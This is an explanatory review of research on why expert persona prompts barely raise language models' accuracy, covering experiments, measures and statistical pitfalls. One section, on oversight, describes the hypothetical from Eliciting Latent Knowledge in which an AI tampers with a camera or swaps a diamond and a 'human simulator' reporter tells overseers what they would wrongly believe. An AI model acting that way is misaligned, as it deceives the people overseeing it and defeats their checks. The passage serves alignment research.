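# Why expert personas barely improve language models' answers: a ceiling already reached, missing knowledge, or knowledge left unexpressed

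## Persona prompts and three explanations of their weak effect

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who to answer as, such as "You are an expert in physics." People put lines like this at the top of their requests hoping to get better answers, but the effect on accuracy is usually small. This persona effect is the model's accuracy on a set of questions with the prompt minus its accuracy on the same questions without it.

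The weak effect of expert personas is a bit puzzling. Language models learn from text by both experts and people who don't understand the subject, so it seems natural that a prompt would have to specify which kind of answer the user wants. There are three plausible explanations. The model may already give its best answer without a persona. It may have no more knowledge than the typical people who wrote its training text, so the prompt has no expertise to bring out. Or it may have better knowledge that the persona prompt fails to bring out.

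### How a text predictor comes to answer questions

A developer first trains a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, forum threads, code and other text. A model with only this training is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a network has to learn a great deal to predict well. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to model, to some extent, what each of them wants.

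This training does not reward answering questions as such. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, and it produced closing brackets and the metadata of a programming notebook, as if the request were part of a data file. Although Opus 4.6 has been trained as an assistant, its output outside the chat format looks much like a base model's.

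Since many kinds of people write, a good predictor has to be able to continue text in the manner of many kinds of people. This is the simulator idea: a base model resembles an engine that can run a great many characters, and none of those characters is the model itself. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, put it in terms of probability. On their account, the model's output is a distribution over the ways *any* person might continue the prompt, where one might have expected a single imagined person. One can write that down, with the sum running over kinds of writer:

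Pr(answer | prompt) = Σ Pr(writer | prompt) × Pr(answer | prompt, writer)

An invented example shows why an expert persona ought to help. Suppose that one in ten of the writers who might continue a question is an expert, and that experts are right 90% of the time and everyone else 50%. Answers drawn from this mixture are right 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54% of the time. If adding "a leading expert replies" raises the experts' share to 80%, accuracy rises to 82%, though the model has learned nothing new. Whether a real network does anything like this is an empirical question, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the character picture is.

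A story from the early days of GPT-3, the large base model that OpenAI released in 2020, made the idea vivid. A user asked it a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question and got a smart one. On the simulator view, the model continued the first prompt with plausible text about the question, and the second with text in which something clever answers it. But this is one user with one question, and a second try can come out right by luck.

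Reynolds and McDonell had two GPT-3 models translate French into English, using a prompt in which a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one on a scale up to 100. The translator prompt scored 26.5 on the smaller model and 32.9 on the larger. When they reran the plain prompt from OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper, it scored 15.9 and 18.7. The translator prompt therefore brought large gains of 10.6 and 14.2 points.

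But they also tried a prompt with no persona, only "French:" followed by the phrase and then "English:". It scored 23.5 on the smaller model and 33.3 on the larger one. The masterful translator prompt scored 3.0 points higher than that on the smaller model and 0.4 lower on the larger one. So most of the apparent effect of expertise probably came from making it obvious that a translation comes next.

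Even so, the result shows that a bad prompt can hide a good deal of ability. The writer Gwern, who began experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020, concluded that a failure with one prompt proves little, because another prompt might work. One of Gwern's examples is the Word in Context benchmark, on which GPT-3 had surprisingly scored below chance until better prompting raised its score above 70%. Gwern's argument is an early form of the third explanation, that the model has the knowledge but the prompt doesn't elicit it.

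### The assistant that answers by default

Most people today talk to models that have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues describe this as choosing and refining one of the many characters the base model can produce.

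In terms of the formula, post-training changes which writer the model predicts by default. If the model already puts 80% of the weight on competent writers before anyone types "You are an expert", the phrase can add little. For example, Marks and colleagues say that base models can write good code but often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation, and that post-training makes the better code more likely. How far this generalises is an open question. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn new encryption schemes, which suggests that later training mostly draws on what's already there, but another in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch.

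In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where language models' default character sits among other roles. They had three post-trained models answer the same 240 questions in up to 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was only 3% of the full range away from the consultants' end. When asked to be a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took on the role but still identified themselves as AI.

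So a user who writes a prompt such as "You are a consultant" is asking for something close to what the model produces anyway. That similarity in character may not extend to knowledge. A good consultant and a bad one might well have the same position along the directions that Lu and colleagues found. Those directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses, and Lu and colleagues think the rest likely reflects the content and syntax of the response.

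In guidance still available in November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts" (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and listed "enhanced accuracy" as the first benefit. In its main example, Claude called a software contract fairly standard when given a plain request, but advised against signing when told it was General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company. The role wasn't the only change, however, because the second prompt also mentioned that the software was for core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion.

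A year later, the version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* that covers Claude Fable 5.2 recommended a role because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". The passage on roles no longer mentions accuracy, though the guide still says that well-chosen examples improve it. The rewording fits the idea that roles now change how an answer sounds more than whether it's right, although it isn't experimental evidence.

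### Asking for a better judge

The question matters for oversight, people's ability to check what AI systems do. Developers train models partly on human judgments of what is true or good. A model trained this way may learn to report what is true, or it may learn to predict what a human judge would say, which differs from the truth only when the judge is wrong.

The standard statement of this worry is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI chooses sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow, and people check the results through a camera. Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The model must in some sense represent the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the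 camera will show. So its owners train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the model's conclusions into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video would believe, and outputs that. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, so the training data can't distinguish them, but when the camera shows a convincing fake, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training even favours the human simulator if the people labelling the cases make mistakes, because it reproduces them. Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which such a model, asked for a superintelligent insight, blames all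 problems on the asker's outgroup.

Persona prompts look like a possible solution here. If the model answers by predicting a human judge, a prompt could ask it to predict a much better one. The simulator idea suggests that this should work, and a human simulator would be far less worrying if anyone could improve the simulated judge by adding a sentence to the prompt. Weak persona effects cast doubt on this, but how worrying they are depends on the explanation. If the default answer already uses the best judgment the model has, the persona is unnecessary. If the model has learned nothing beyond what typical writers know, it can't simulate a better judge. The third explanation is more troubling, because it means the model has learned facts that would change people's minds but leaves them out even when prompted to answer as an expert.

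Even a persona prompt that worked perfectly would give only what the expert could understand. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach the human judges as much as possible, so that much better-informed people produce the training labels. They object that a bad reporter could then predict the best-informed judge, and would still miss an attack that exploited, say, a fact about transistors that depends on physics this judge doesn't understand. Their proposal changes the training labels rather than the prompt, but the same limit applies. They are reasoning about the worst case, and ordinary test questions are much less demanding because people can check the answers.

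### Five accuracies and two questions

Suppose that a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues observe that the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. The sentence on the page is the same either way. A wrong answer from a language model poses the same problem, so telling the explanations apart takes more than a comparison of answers with and without a persona. It takes five measurements:

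- D is the model's accuracy by default, with no persona prompt.
- P is its accuracy with the best persona prompt.
- E is its accuracy with the best method that uses outputs only, for instance worked examples, or a vote over many attempts.
- I is the accuracy of the best internal readout, such as a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.
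- W is the accuracy of typical writers, the sort of people whose text the model learned from.

The letters are this report's own shorthand. All five quantities must use the same score on the same questions to be comparable. Researchers often report probes by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, and subtracting an accuracy of 70% from an AUC of 0.8 doesn't give a meaningful gap. The experimenter also has to choose the persona on separate questions. Otherwise, with enough personas, one will score highest by luck, and P will be too high. For the same reason, choosing the method behind E and training the readout behind I also require separate questions.

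All three explanations start from the observation that P is about equal to D. The *ceiling explanation* adds that I is also about equal to D, so the default answer already uses the model's best judgment. The *missing-knowledge explanation* adds that I is no higher than W, so the model has no knowledge beyond that of typical writers. The *unexpressed-knowledge explanation* adds that I is clearly higher than both D and P, so the model has knowledge that personas fail to bring out.

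Put this way, the explanations turn out to answer two different questions. One is whether there's a gap between what the model stores and what it expresses, which is a matter of I against D. The other is whether what it stores exceeds what typical writers know, which is a matter of I against W. The answers can combine in any way:

| | I no higher than W | I well above W |
|---|---|---|
| **I about equal to D** | Ceiling and missing knowledge are both true | Ceiling alone is true |
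| **I well above D** | The model expresses less than it stores, but stores nothing beyond typical writers | The model expresses less than it stores, and stores more than typical writers know |

The ceiling and missing-knowledge explanations can therefore both be true. If D, P, I and W are all near 70%, the model is already performing as well as it can, and its best performance is no better than a typical writer's. Missing knowledge explains the weak effect of personas only if the model is also near its ceiling. If a model has D at 60% and both I and W at 70%, it has no more knowledge than typical writers, but a good persona could still raise its score by ten points. If the persona doesn't raise the score, missing knowledge can't be the reason.

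E matters once I is above D. If E is well above P, the knowledge was within reach and the persona was a poor tool for elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has. If E stays near D while I is high, no known way of questioning the model gets the knowledge out, which should concern people who rely on asking it questions.

Gwern's point about prompts also applies to internal readouts. I is the accuracy of the best readout found so far. If I is well above D on fresh questions, that is good evidence of a gap, but a gap may exist even when they are equal, because a better readout may not have been found yet.

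## What experiments with expert personas found

### Accuracy on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) reported the first large test of personas on factual questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The roles included 112 occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. The nine models came from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and had from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some prompts told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer") and others told it who it was talking to.

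None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy over asking the question alone. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. For two of the Qwen models, including the largest, no role made a detectable difference. Roles from the right field, such as a lawyer on law questions, beat roles from other fields by only 0.4 percentage points. In the invented mixture of writers described earlier, asking for an expert added 28 points.

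Zheng and colleagues then tested whether choosing a different role for each question would help. They first counted a question as correct if any of the 162 roles led the model to the right answer. Accuracy rose a lot, although with 162 tries at a four-option question, some role will often be right by luck. Users can't choose roles this way because it requires knowing the answers, so the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance. One method chose the role whose wording was closest to the question. Another used a classifier to identify the question's field, with 78.1% accuracy, and then chose the role from that field with the best record. A third used a classifier to predict which roles would lead to the correct answer. Most of these methods were only slightly better than choosing a role at random, and on Qwen they were worse.

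If some roles reliably brought out knowledge that others didn't, these methods should have found at least part of the pattern. Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the better roles were more common words, were more similar to the question, or made the prompt more predictable. All three properties correlated weakly with accuracy, and some of the correlations changed sign from model to model. They conclude that the effect of a given persona may be largely random.

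Expert personas also seem to make little difference in medicine, where a professional role might be expected to matter more. Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, gave six models seven doctor roles on three sets of medical exam questions. Scores with the roles differed by less than two points from scores with a plain request or with an irrelevant sentence in the same place. On questions from the US licensing exam, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.4% as a medical student and 89.8% as an expert doctor. GPT-4o scored 80.2% as a student and 78.2% as an expert.

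Liang and colleagues also examined the layers through which three of the Qwen models process a prompt. Assigning a role changed the processing mostly in the early and middle layers, and the differences faded in the later ones. They then switched off the 5% of units that responded most to a given role, in the four layers that responded most. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this lowered the score by 5.1 points for the resident, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. Switching off one role's units while the model played another role lowered scores about as much, so they found no sign that the model uses separate units for different kinds of doctor.

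This fits the idea that a role changes the style of an answer and leaves the underlying reasoning alone. But I wouldn't put it more strongly than that, 

because the prompts share the same exam questions and differ only in the description of the doctor. Much of the internal processing would look alike in any case.

### What a persona ought to do

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked what effect a persona should have. They proposed three criteria and measured each on nine open models and 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in mathematics, logic, law, physics and other subjects.

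*Expertise advantage* is the persona effect for experts, or the model's score when told to act as an expert in the subject minus its score with no persona. It shouldn't be negative, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues don't require it to be positive, since a good model should ideally be competent without being told to be.

*Robustness* measures the effect of persona details that are irrelevant to the task, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". It is the lowest score with any such persona minus the score with no persona, and is ideally zero.

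*Fidelity* is about whether relevant attributes have the effect one would expect, so that a college-educated persona does better than an uneducated one. The measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the expected order of the personas with their actual order:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose scores are expected to rise from the broad expert to the focused expert to the niche expert, and the actual scores are 60%, 62% and 61%. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

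The models did fairly well on the first criterion. Expert personas were harmless or helpful in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But "harmless" includes every task with no significant change, and those were common. Llama-3.1-70B did best with a focused expert persona, improving on 37% of tasks and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with a niche expert persona got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

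The relevant attributes had small effects on average. Each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points, each step closer to the task's subject added 0.2, and each step in specialization added 0.8. Moving from an expert in an unrelated field to one in the right field takes two steps, which together add about 0.4 points, the same difference Zheng and colleagues found with other models and questions.

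The specialization result is a bit hard to interpret. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had another model read each question and describe an expert to suit it, so a question might get an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization. The more specialized the expert, the more the persona reveals about the question's topic, so some of the gain may come from that hint. The prompt "This question is about Minoan civilization" might work just as well.

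The irrelevant details had the largest effects. A name or a favourite colour could lower a model's score by almost 30 points. Depending on the model, such details significantly changed the result on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse. The robustness measure somewhat exaggerates the harm because it is based on the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it will tend to fall below zero by chance. But names and colours also significantly lowered accuracy in a regression that averaged over them, so the harm is probably real.

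Larger models were no more robust to irrelevant persona attributes than small ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models that these attributes shouldn't affect quality, and having a model answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. These fixes reduced the attributes' effect in models of 70 billion parameters or more, but made smaller models worse.

### When an expert persona lowers the score

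Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas themselves lowered accuracy. They wrote each persona at three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

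Their proposed explanation is that a persona might push the model towards following instructions, which it learned in post-training, at the expense of recalling facts, which it mostly learned earlier. If so, personas should help with tone, format and refusals but lower scores on tests of knowledge.

Two of their findings support this. Longer personas did more damage, and the models that developers had optimized more for system prompts lost more accuracy. The full results for five models show how uneven the losses were:

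| MMLU accuracy | No added persona | Random persona | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

In tests by Hu and colleagues, a persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science questions from 77.3% to 21.8%. The persona was a generic "helpful" one, not a social scientist. It's hard to believe that it made the model lose that much knowledge, since guessing would give 25% and the model scored 68.0% on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects with the same persona.

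The scoring method may be part of the reason. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and taking the highest, rather than letting the model write out an answer. A persona that makes a model more inclined to begin with a sentence could change those probabilities without affecting what the model knows. Llama also lost 4.4 points when they replaced its standard system prompt with an empty one, so its score was sensitive to changes that involved no persona.

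Hu and colleagues also didn't test this explanation directly. They didn't measure factual recall inside the models, and they didn't try neutral text of the same length as the personas, which would show whether the damage comes from playing a role or just from having more text in front of the question. In the table, a matched persona does better than a random one for two models, worse for two and the same for one. Having a persona at all mattered much more than which one it was.

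An expert persona can also lower accuracy on some cases while raising it on others. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical language models on triage, deciding whether a patient should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. When the models answered as emergency physicians or nurses, accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on 1,466 emergency-department cases and fell by about 10 points on 201 routine ones.

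The emergency personas also made the models recommend emergency care more often overall, which could explain much of both results. Suppose a model sends 70 of 100 real emergencies and 20 of 100 routine patients to the emergency department. A persona that makes the model more cautious might raise those numbers to 90 and 30. Accuracy would rise by 20 points on emergencies and fall by 10 on routine cases, but the model might be no better at telling them apart. Abdullahi and colleagues point out that the two effects mostly cancel in the overall average, so a weak average effect can hide large changes in how a model answers.

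A similar shift occurs when models predict how difficult exam questions are for students. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a weak-student persona made most models better at identifying hard questions and worse at identifying easy ones. GPT-4.1's score for hard questions rose from 0.189 to 0.575 out of 1. Across most measures, though, the student personas had mixed and generally limited effects.

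### Open-ended answers

Personas have a larger effect when the model writes a full answer. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which another language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. In their main comparison, long expert personas raised scores for writing, for extracting information (by 0.65), and for science and engineering (by 0.60). Scores fell by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics.

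Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When given a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, but there is only one. The persona's full description included double-checking every arithmetic operation.

These changes weren't consistent across models. The matched persona raised Llama-3.1-8B's extraction score from 5.55 to 7.20 but lowered Mistral-7B's from 8.98 to 6.25, and Mistral's writing got worse too. With only ten questions in each category, a few answers can change a score a lot. The safety results are more convincing. A "safety monitor" persona raised refusals on all three sets of harmful requests in the main comparison. On one set of 79 attempts to get around a model's restrictions, the refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals. However, a persona that made the model refuse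 every request would score even higher on this measure.

Two of the models had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. For these, a random persona did about as well as a matched one. The average MT-Bench scores were 6.75 and 6.73 for one model, and 6.73 with either kind of persona for the other. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured prompt triggers the models' learned reasoning, so who it describes matters little. However, the second model averaged 6.78 without any persona, so its gains in some categories came with losses in others.

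Hu and colleagues built PRISM to keep the gains from personas without the losses. It trains a model to answer as it would with a persona and adds a switch that controls when it does so. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the average MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, mostly because the switch turned on for only about 6% of MMLU questions.

Hu and colleagues' first attempt at training the switch shows a danger in having models judge open-ended answers. They had each model rate its own answers, and Mistral-7B chose the answer it wrote under the mathematician persona in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when scored by a separate model, this persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. They concluded that Mistral was favoring long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were correct.

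It therefore helps to score different qualities separately, as Xiao, Liu and colleagues did in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026). They had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with no role, with a generic expert role, or with one of 38 detailed roles that an automatic search picked to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers on a five-point scale without being shown which prompt had produced them.

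With roles chosen by the best search method, depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01. The overall average was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one. Roles did slightly better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and worse on requests for explanations, such as how interest rates affect inflation. Having a language model choose the role from a shortlist gave better answers than taking the closest match. Xiao and colleagues also found that roles made answers longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, which might partly explain why a judge sees more expertise in them.

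*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and had eight models answer each request with and without the role. The role improved expert depth in seven of the eight, by nearly 20 percentage points in the four Qwen3.5 models, 7.7 in GPT-5.4 and 1.0 in Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. The gains remained after adjustment for length, and human raters mostly agreed with the model that judged depth, so the improvement probably isn't just an effect of longer answers.

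In one example, a model asked for a program to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries gave a generic answer. When the words "as a data scientist" were added to the request, it brought up the small number of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual fluids for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer's score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. This is some evidence for unexpressed knowledge, since the model evidently had this information but left it out of its default answer. However, leaving information out of an open-ended answer is different from getting a factual question wrong.

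It is unclear whether personas made the answers more accurate. The main judge gave seven of the eight models higher marks for correctness when they had a persona, but the direction of the effect changed when Ji and colleagues used judges from other companies. Personas also made the models worse at following instructions. Each request came with rules that a program could check without a judge, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences", and the share of answers that followed all of them fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. Adjusting for length made almost no difference to this drop.

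These are also the newest models in the studies described here. The tests of factual accuracy mostly used open models from 2024, many of them small. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether expert personas make Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little depth, which might suggest that better models have less to gain, but the older Llama-3.3-70B also gained little.

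Expert personas raise accuracy on factual questions very little, but they change the style and content of open-ended answers much more. Irrelevant details can also do noticeable harm, as when a model gets worse at mathematics after being told its favourite colour. The ceiling, missing-knowledge and unexpressed-knowledge explanations all address the small gain in accuracy, but they do not account for the harm from irrelevant details.

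## How an experiment can miss a persona effect

A test can show only small gains in accuracy even when an expert persona helps, for instance because the questions are too easy or too few.

### Room to improve

A model that already scores 99% on a benchmark can gain at most one percentage point from a persona. If the answer key is wrong on the remaining 1% of questions, answering them correctly won't raise the score.

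Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are within statistical noise. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

Under the ceiling explanation, a model already uses its best judgment without a persona, which can be true even if it scores only 70% on hard questions. A benchmark's ceiling is a separate limit, the maximum score. If a model already scores 99%, a persona can barely raise the score, so we learn almost nothing from a weak effect about which explanation is right.

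None of the models that Hu and colleagues tested scored above 72% on MMLU, so lack of room for improvement wasn't the main problem for them. It would matter more for newer models. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, without extended reasoning, scored 96% on RACE, a reading test, and 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Multiple-choice questions also shrink a persona's measured effect, because a model gets some of them right by guessing. Suppose a persona lets a model correctly answer four questions in every hundred that it would otherwise have guessed at. With four options per question, it would have guessed one of those four right on average, so its score rises by only three points. If it could already rule out two wrong options on each, it would have guessed two right, so its score rises by only two.

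Eltahir and colleagues measured how much models gain from ruling options out. They took several questions about the same passage, pooled all the options into one list, and had the model match each question to its answer. On QuALITY, a test with long passages, accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest model and by 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. The longer list didn't cause the drop, because no model lost accuracy when the wrong options came from unrelated passages. The study didn't test personas, but pooled questions would leave more room for a persona to improve accuracy.

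### How many questions it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions that someone might have asked. A different sample would give a somewhat different score. Take a model with 70% accuracy on 2,410 questions, the number that Zheng and colleagues used. If a researcher compares the two overall scores, with and without a persona, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

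1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 2,410) ≈ 2.6 points

A paired comparison is more precise. Both prompts get the same questions, so the researcher can look at each question in turn, and only those that switch between right and wrong add noise. If 10% of them switch, in about equal numbers each way, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.10 / 2,410) ≈ 1.3 points

With 100 questions, the margin of error for a paired comparison is about 6 points. A two-point gain from a persona would therefore be detectable in a paired comparison on 2,410 questions, but not in an unpaired one, and not in either kind on 100 questions. The regression that Zheng and colleagues describe adjusts for the model but not for the question, so it probably loses some of the precision of a paired comparison, though pooling several models and four wordings of each prompt recovers some.

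The margin also makes a test look more sensitive than it is, because an effect of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the multiplier has to rise from 1.96 to 2.8. The smallest effect a test can detect with that probability is then about 1.8 points with 2,410 questions and 9 points with 100. Detecting the 0.4-point advantage of roles from the right field in a single paired comparison would take about 49,000 questions.

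Asking each question several times helps detect smaller differences when a model's answers vary from run to run. In Miller's worked example, an evaluation with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted the tasks on which an expert persona made a significant difference. If 10% of answers switched, the margin of error for a paired comparison would be 4.4 points on their smallest task (200 questions) and 1.7 on their largest (1,351). The persona could therefore have had an effect of a point or two on many tasks with "no significant change". When they pooled the tasks and models in one regression, experts tailored to each question brought significant gains, while a fixed expert for each task had a positive effect that wasn't significant.

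To show that a persona has no effect, researchers need to decide in advance how small an effect counts as none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that sets this threshold. Kaplan's method also compares a model with itself, where there is no true difference, and includes changes with a known effect to check that the test can detect them.

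If the researchers count anything within one point as no effect, they can conclude there is no effect only when the whole margin of error falls within one point of zero. On 2,410 questions with 10% of answers switching, even a measured effect of exactly zero would narrowly fail this test.

### Changes that cancel out

A persona might correct 120 wrong answers and turn 120 correct answers into wrong ones. The persona effect would then be zero, even though the persona changed the result on about a tenth of the 2,410 questions.

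The standard test for paired answers, as Card and colleagues explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), is McNemar's test. It uses only the questions on which one prompt succeeds and the other fails. With b gains and c losses, an approximate version is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If a persona corrects 140 answers and spoils 100, McNemar's test gives a z of about 2.6, which is significant. If it corrects 120 and spoils 120, z is zero, even though 240 results changed. The test measures only the net change, so researchers should report the gains and losses separately. They should also run the plain prompt twice to see how many results change without a persona. If 8% switch between right and wrong across two identical runs, a persona that switches 10% has had very little effect.

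In most of the models Zheng and colleagues tested, roles probably caused few gains and losses that cancelled each other out. They listed each role's accuracy on every question and measured how similar the lists were. For Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the similarity was mostly close to 1. Two unrelated lists, each with 70% of answers right, would have a similarity of about 0.7, so these models mostly got the same questions right whatever the role. FLAN-T5's answers varied more.

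A persona's effects can also cancel out across different kinds of question, as they did when emergency personas helped with urgent patients and hurt with routine ones. Scoring each kind separately would reveal this, but researchers have to choose the categories beforehand, because with enough categories a persona will seem to help in one of them by luck.

Some persona effects don't show up in right-or-wrong scores. Ji and colleagues scored whether outputs such as plans, code and checklists were complete and usable. A persona raised this score by 10 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A multiple-choice test that accepts only an option's letter wouldn't detect either change.

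### The best of many personas

Trying many personas can create the opposite error, making personas seem to have more potential than they do. Zheng and colleagues scored each question using the best of 162 roles for that question and presented the result as an upper bound. Suppose a model doesn't know any of the answers, and each role has an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly. The chance that at least one role answers a given question correctly is 1 − 0.95^162, or more than 99.9%, so the model would seem to need only the right persona for each question.

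Real roles aren't independent. If all 162 always gave the same answer, they would amount to a single try, with a 5% chance of a hit. If they fell into ten groups, with the roles in each group always giving the same answer, the chance would be about 40%. Since most of the models got mostly the same questions right in every role, luck probably inflated the upper bound far less than the independent case suggests.

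Picking one best persona for the whole benchmark causes a smaller version of the same problem. If no persona had any effect and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring of 162 would beat the plain prompt by about 1.7 points on 2,410 questions by chance, again with 10% of answers switching.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the probability that all t of them do is F(k)^t. The expected score of the best guesser is therefore:

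(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

On 100 two-option questions, a single random guesser scores 50% on average, but the best of ten scores 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts in each of 288 combinations of model, task and number of worked examples. The best prompt beat the score expected from a single random guesser in 255 combinations, but in 56 of those it did no better than the best random guesser would.

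Choosing the persona on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes the effect of luck, because luck doesn't carry over between sets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the winning prompt scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher when they picked and scored it on the same questions than when they repeatedly picked on one part of the questions and scored on the rest.

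Their own estimate of the inflation is larger, at 1 to 3 points. But they measured it against a rule that weights every prompt on the shortlist almost equally, so the estimate also includes real differences between good and bad prompts.

Zheng and colleagues tested ways of choosing a role on held-out questions, but these were only a fifth of the total, or about 482. With 10% of answers switching, the margin of error on that set is 2.8 points, so a method that gained two points could easily have looked useless.

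### What else a persona prompt adds

"You are an expert in physics" adds an identity, but it also makes the prompt longer and hints at the topic. A fair test needs other prompts that share some of these features:

| Text added before a physics question | What it shares with the expert persona |
|---|---|
| "You are an expert in medieval history" | A role and a claim of expertise |
| "Your favorite color is green" | A personal detail |
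| "The next question is about physics" | The topic |
| Neutral text of the same length | Only the extra words |

Without such controls, an experiment can miss a real effect. If the expert identity adds two points and the extra text takes away two, the measured persona effect is zero. Something like this may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The model did better with a matched persona than with a random one, but it did best with the plain prompt.

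Many early studies couldn't separate these effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Some didn't test the model without a persona, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers.

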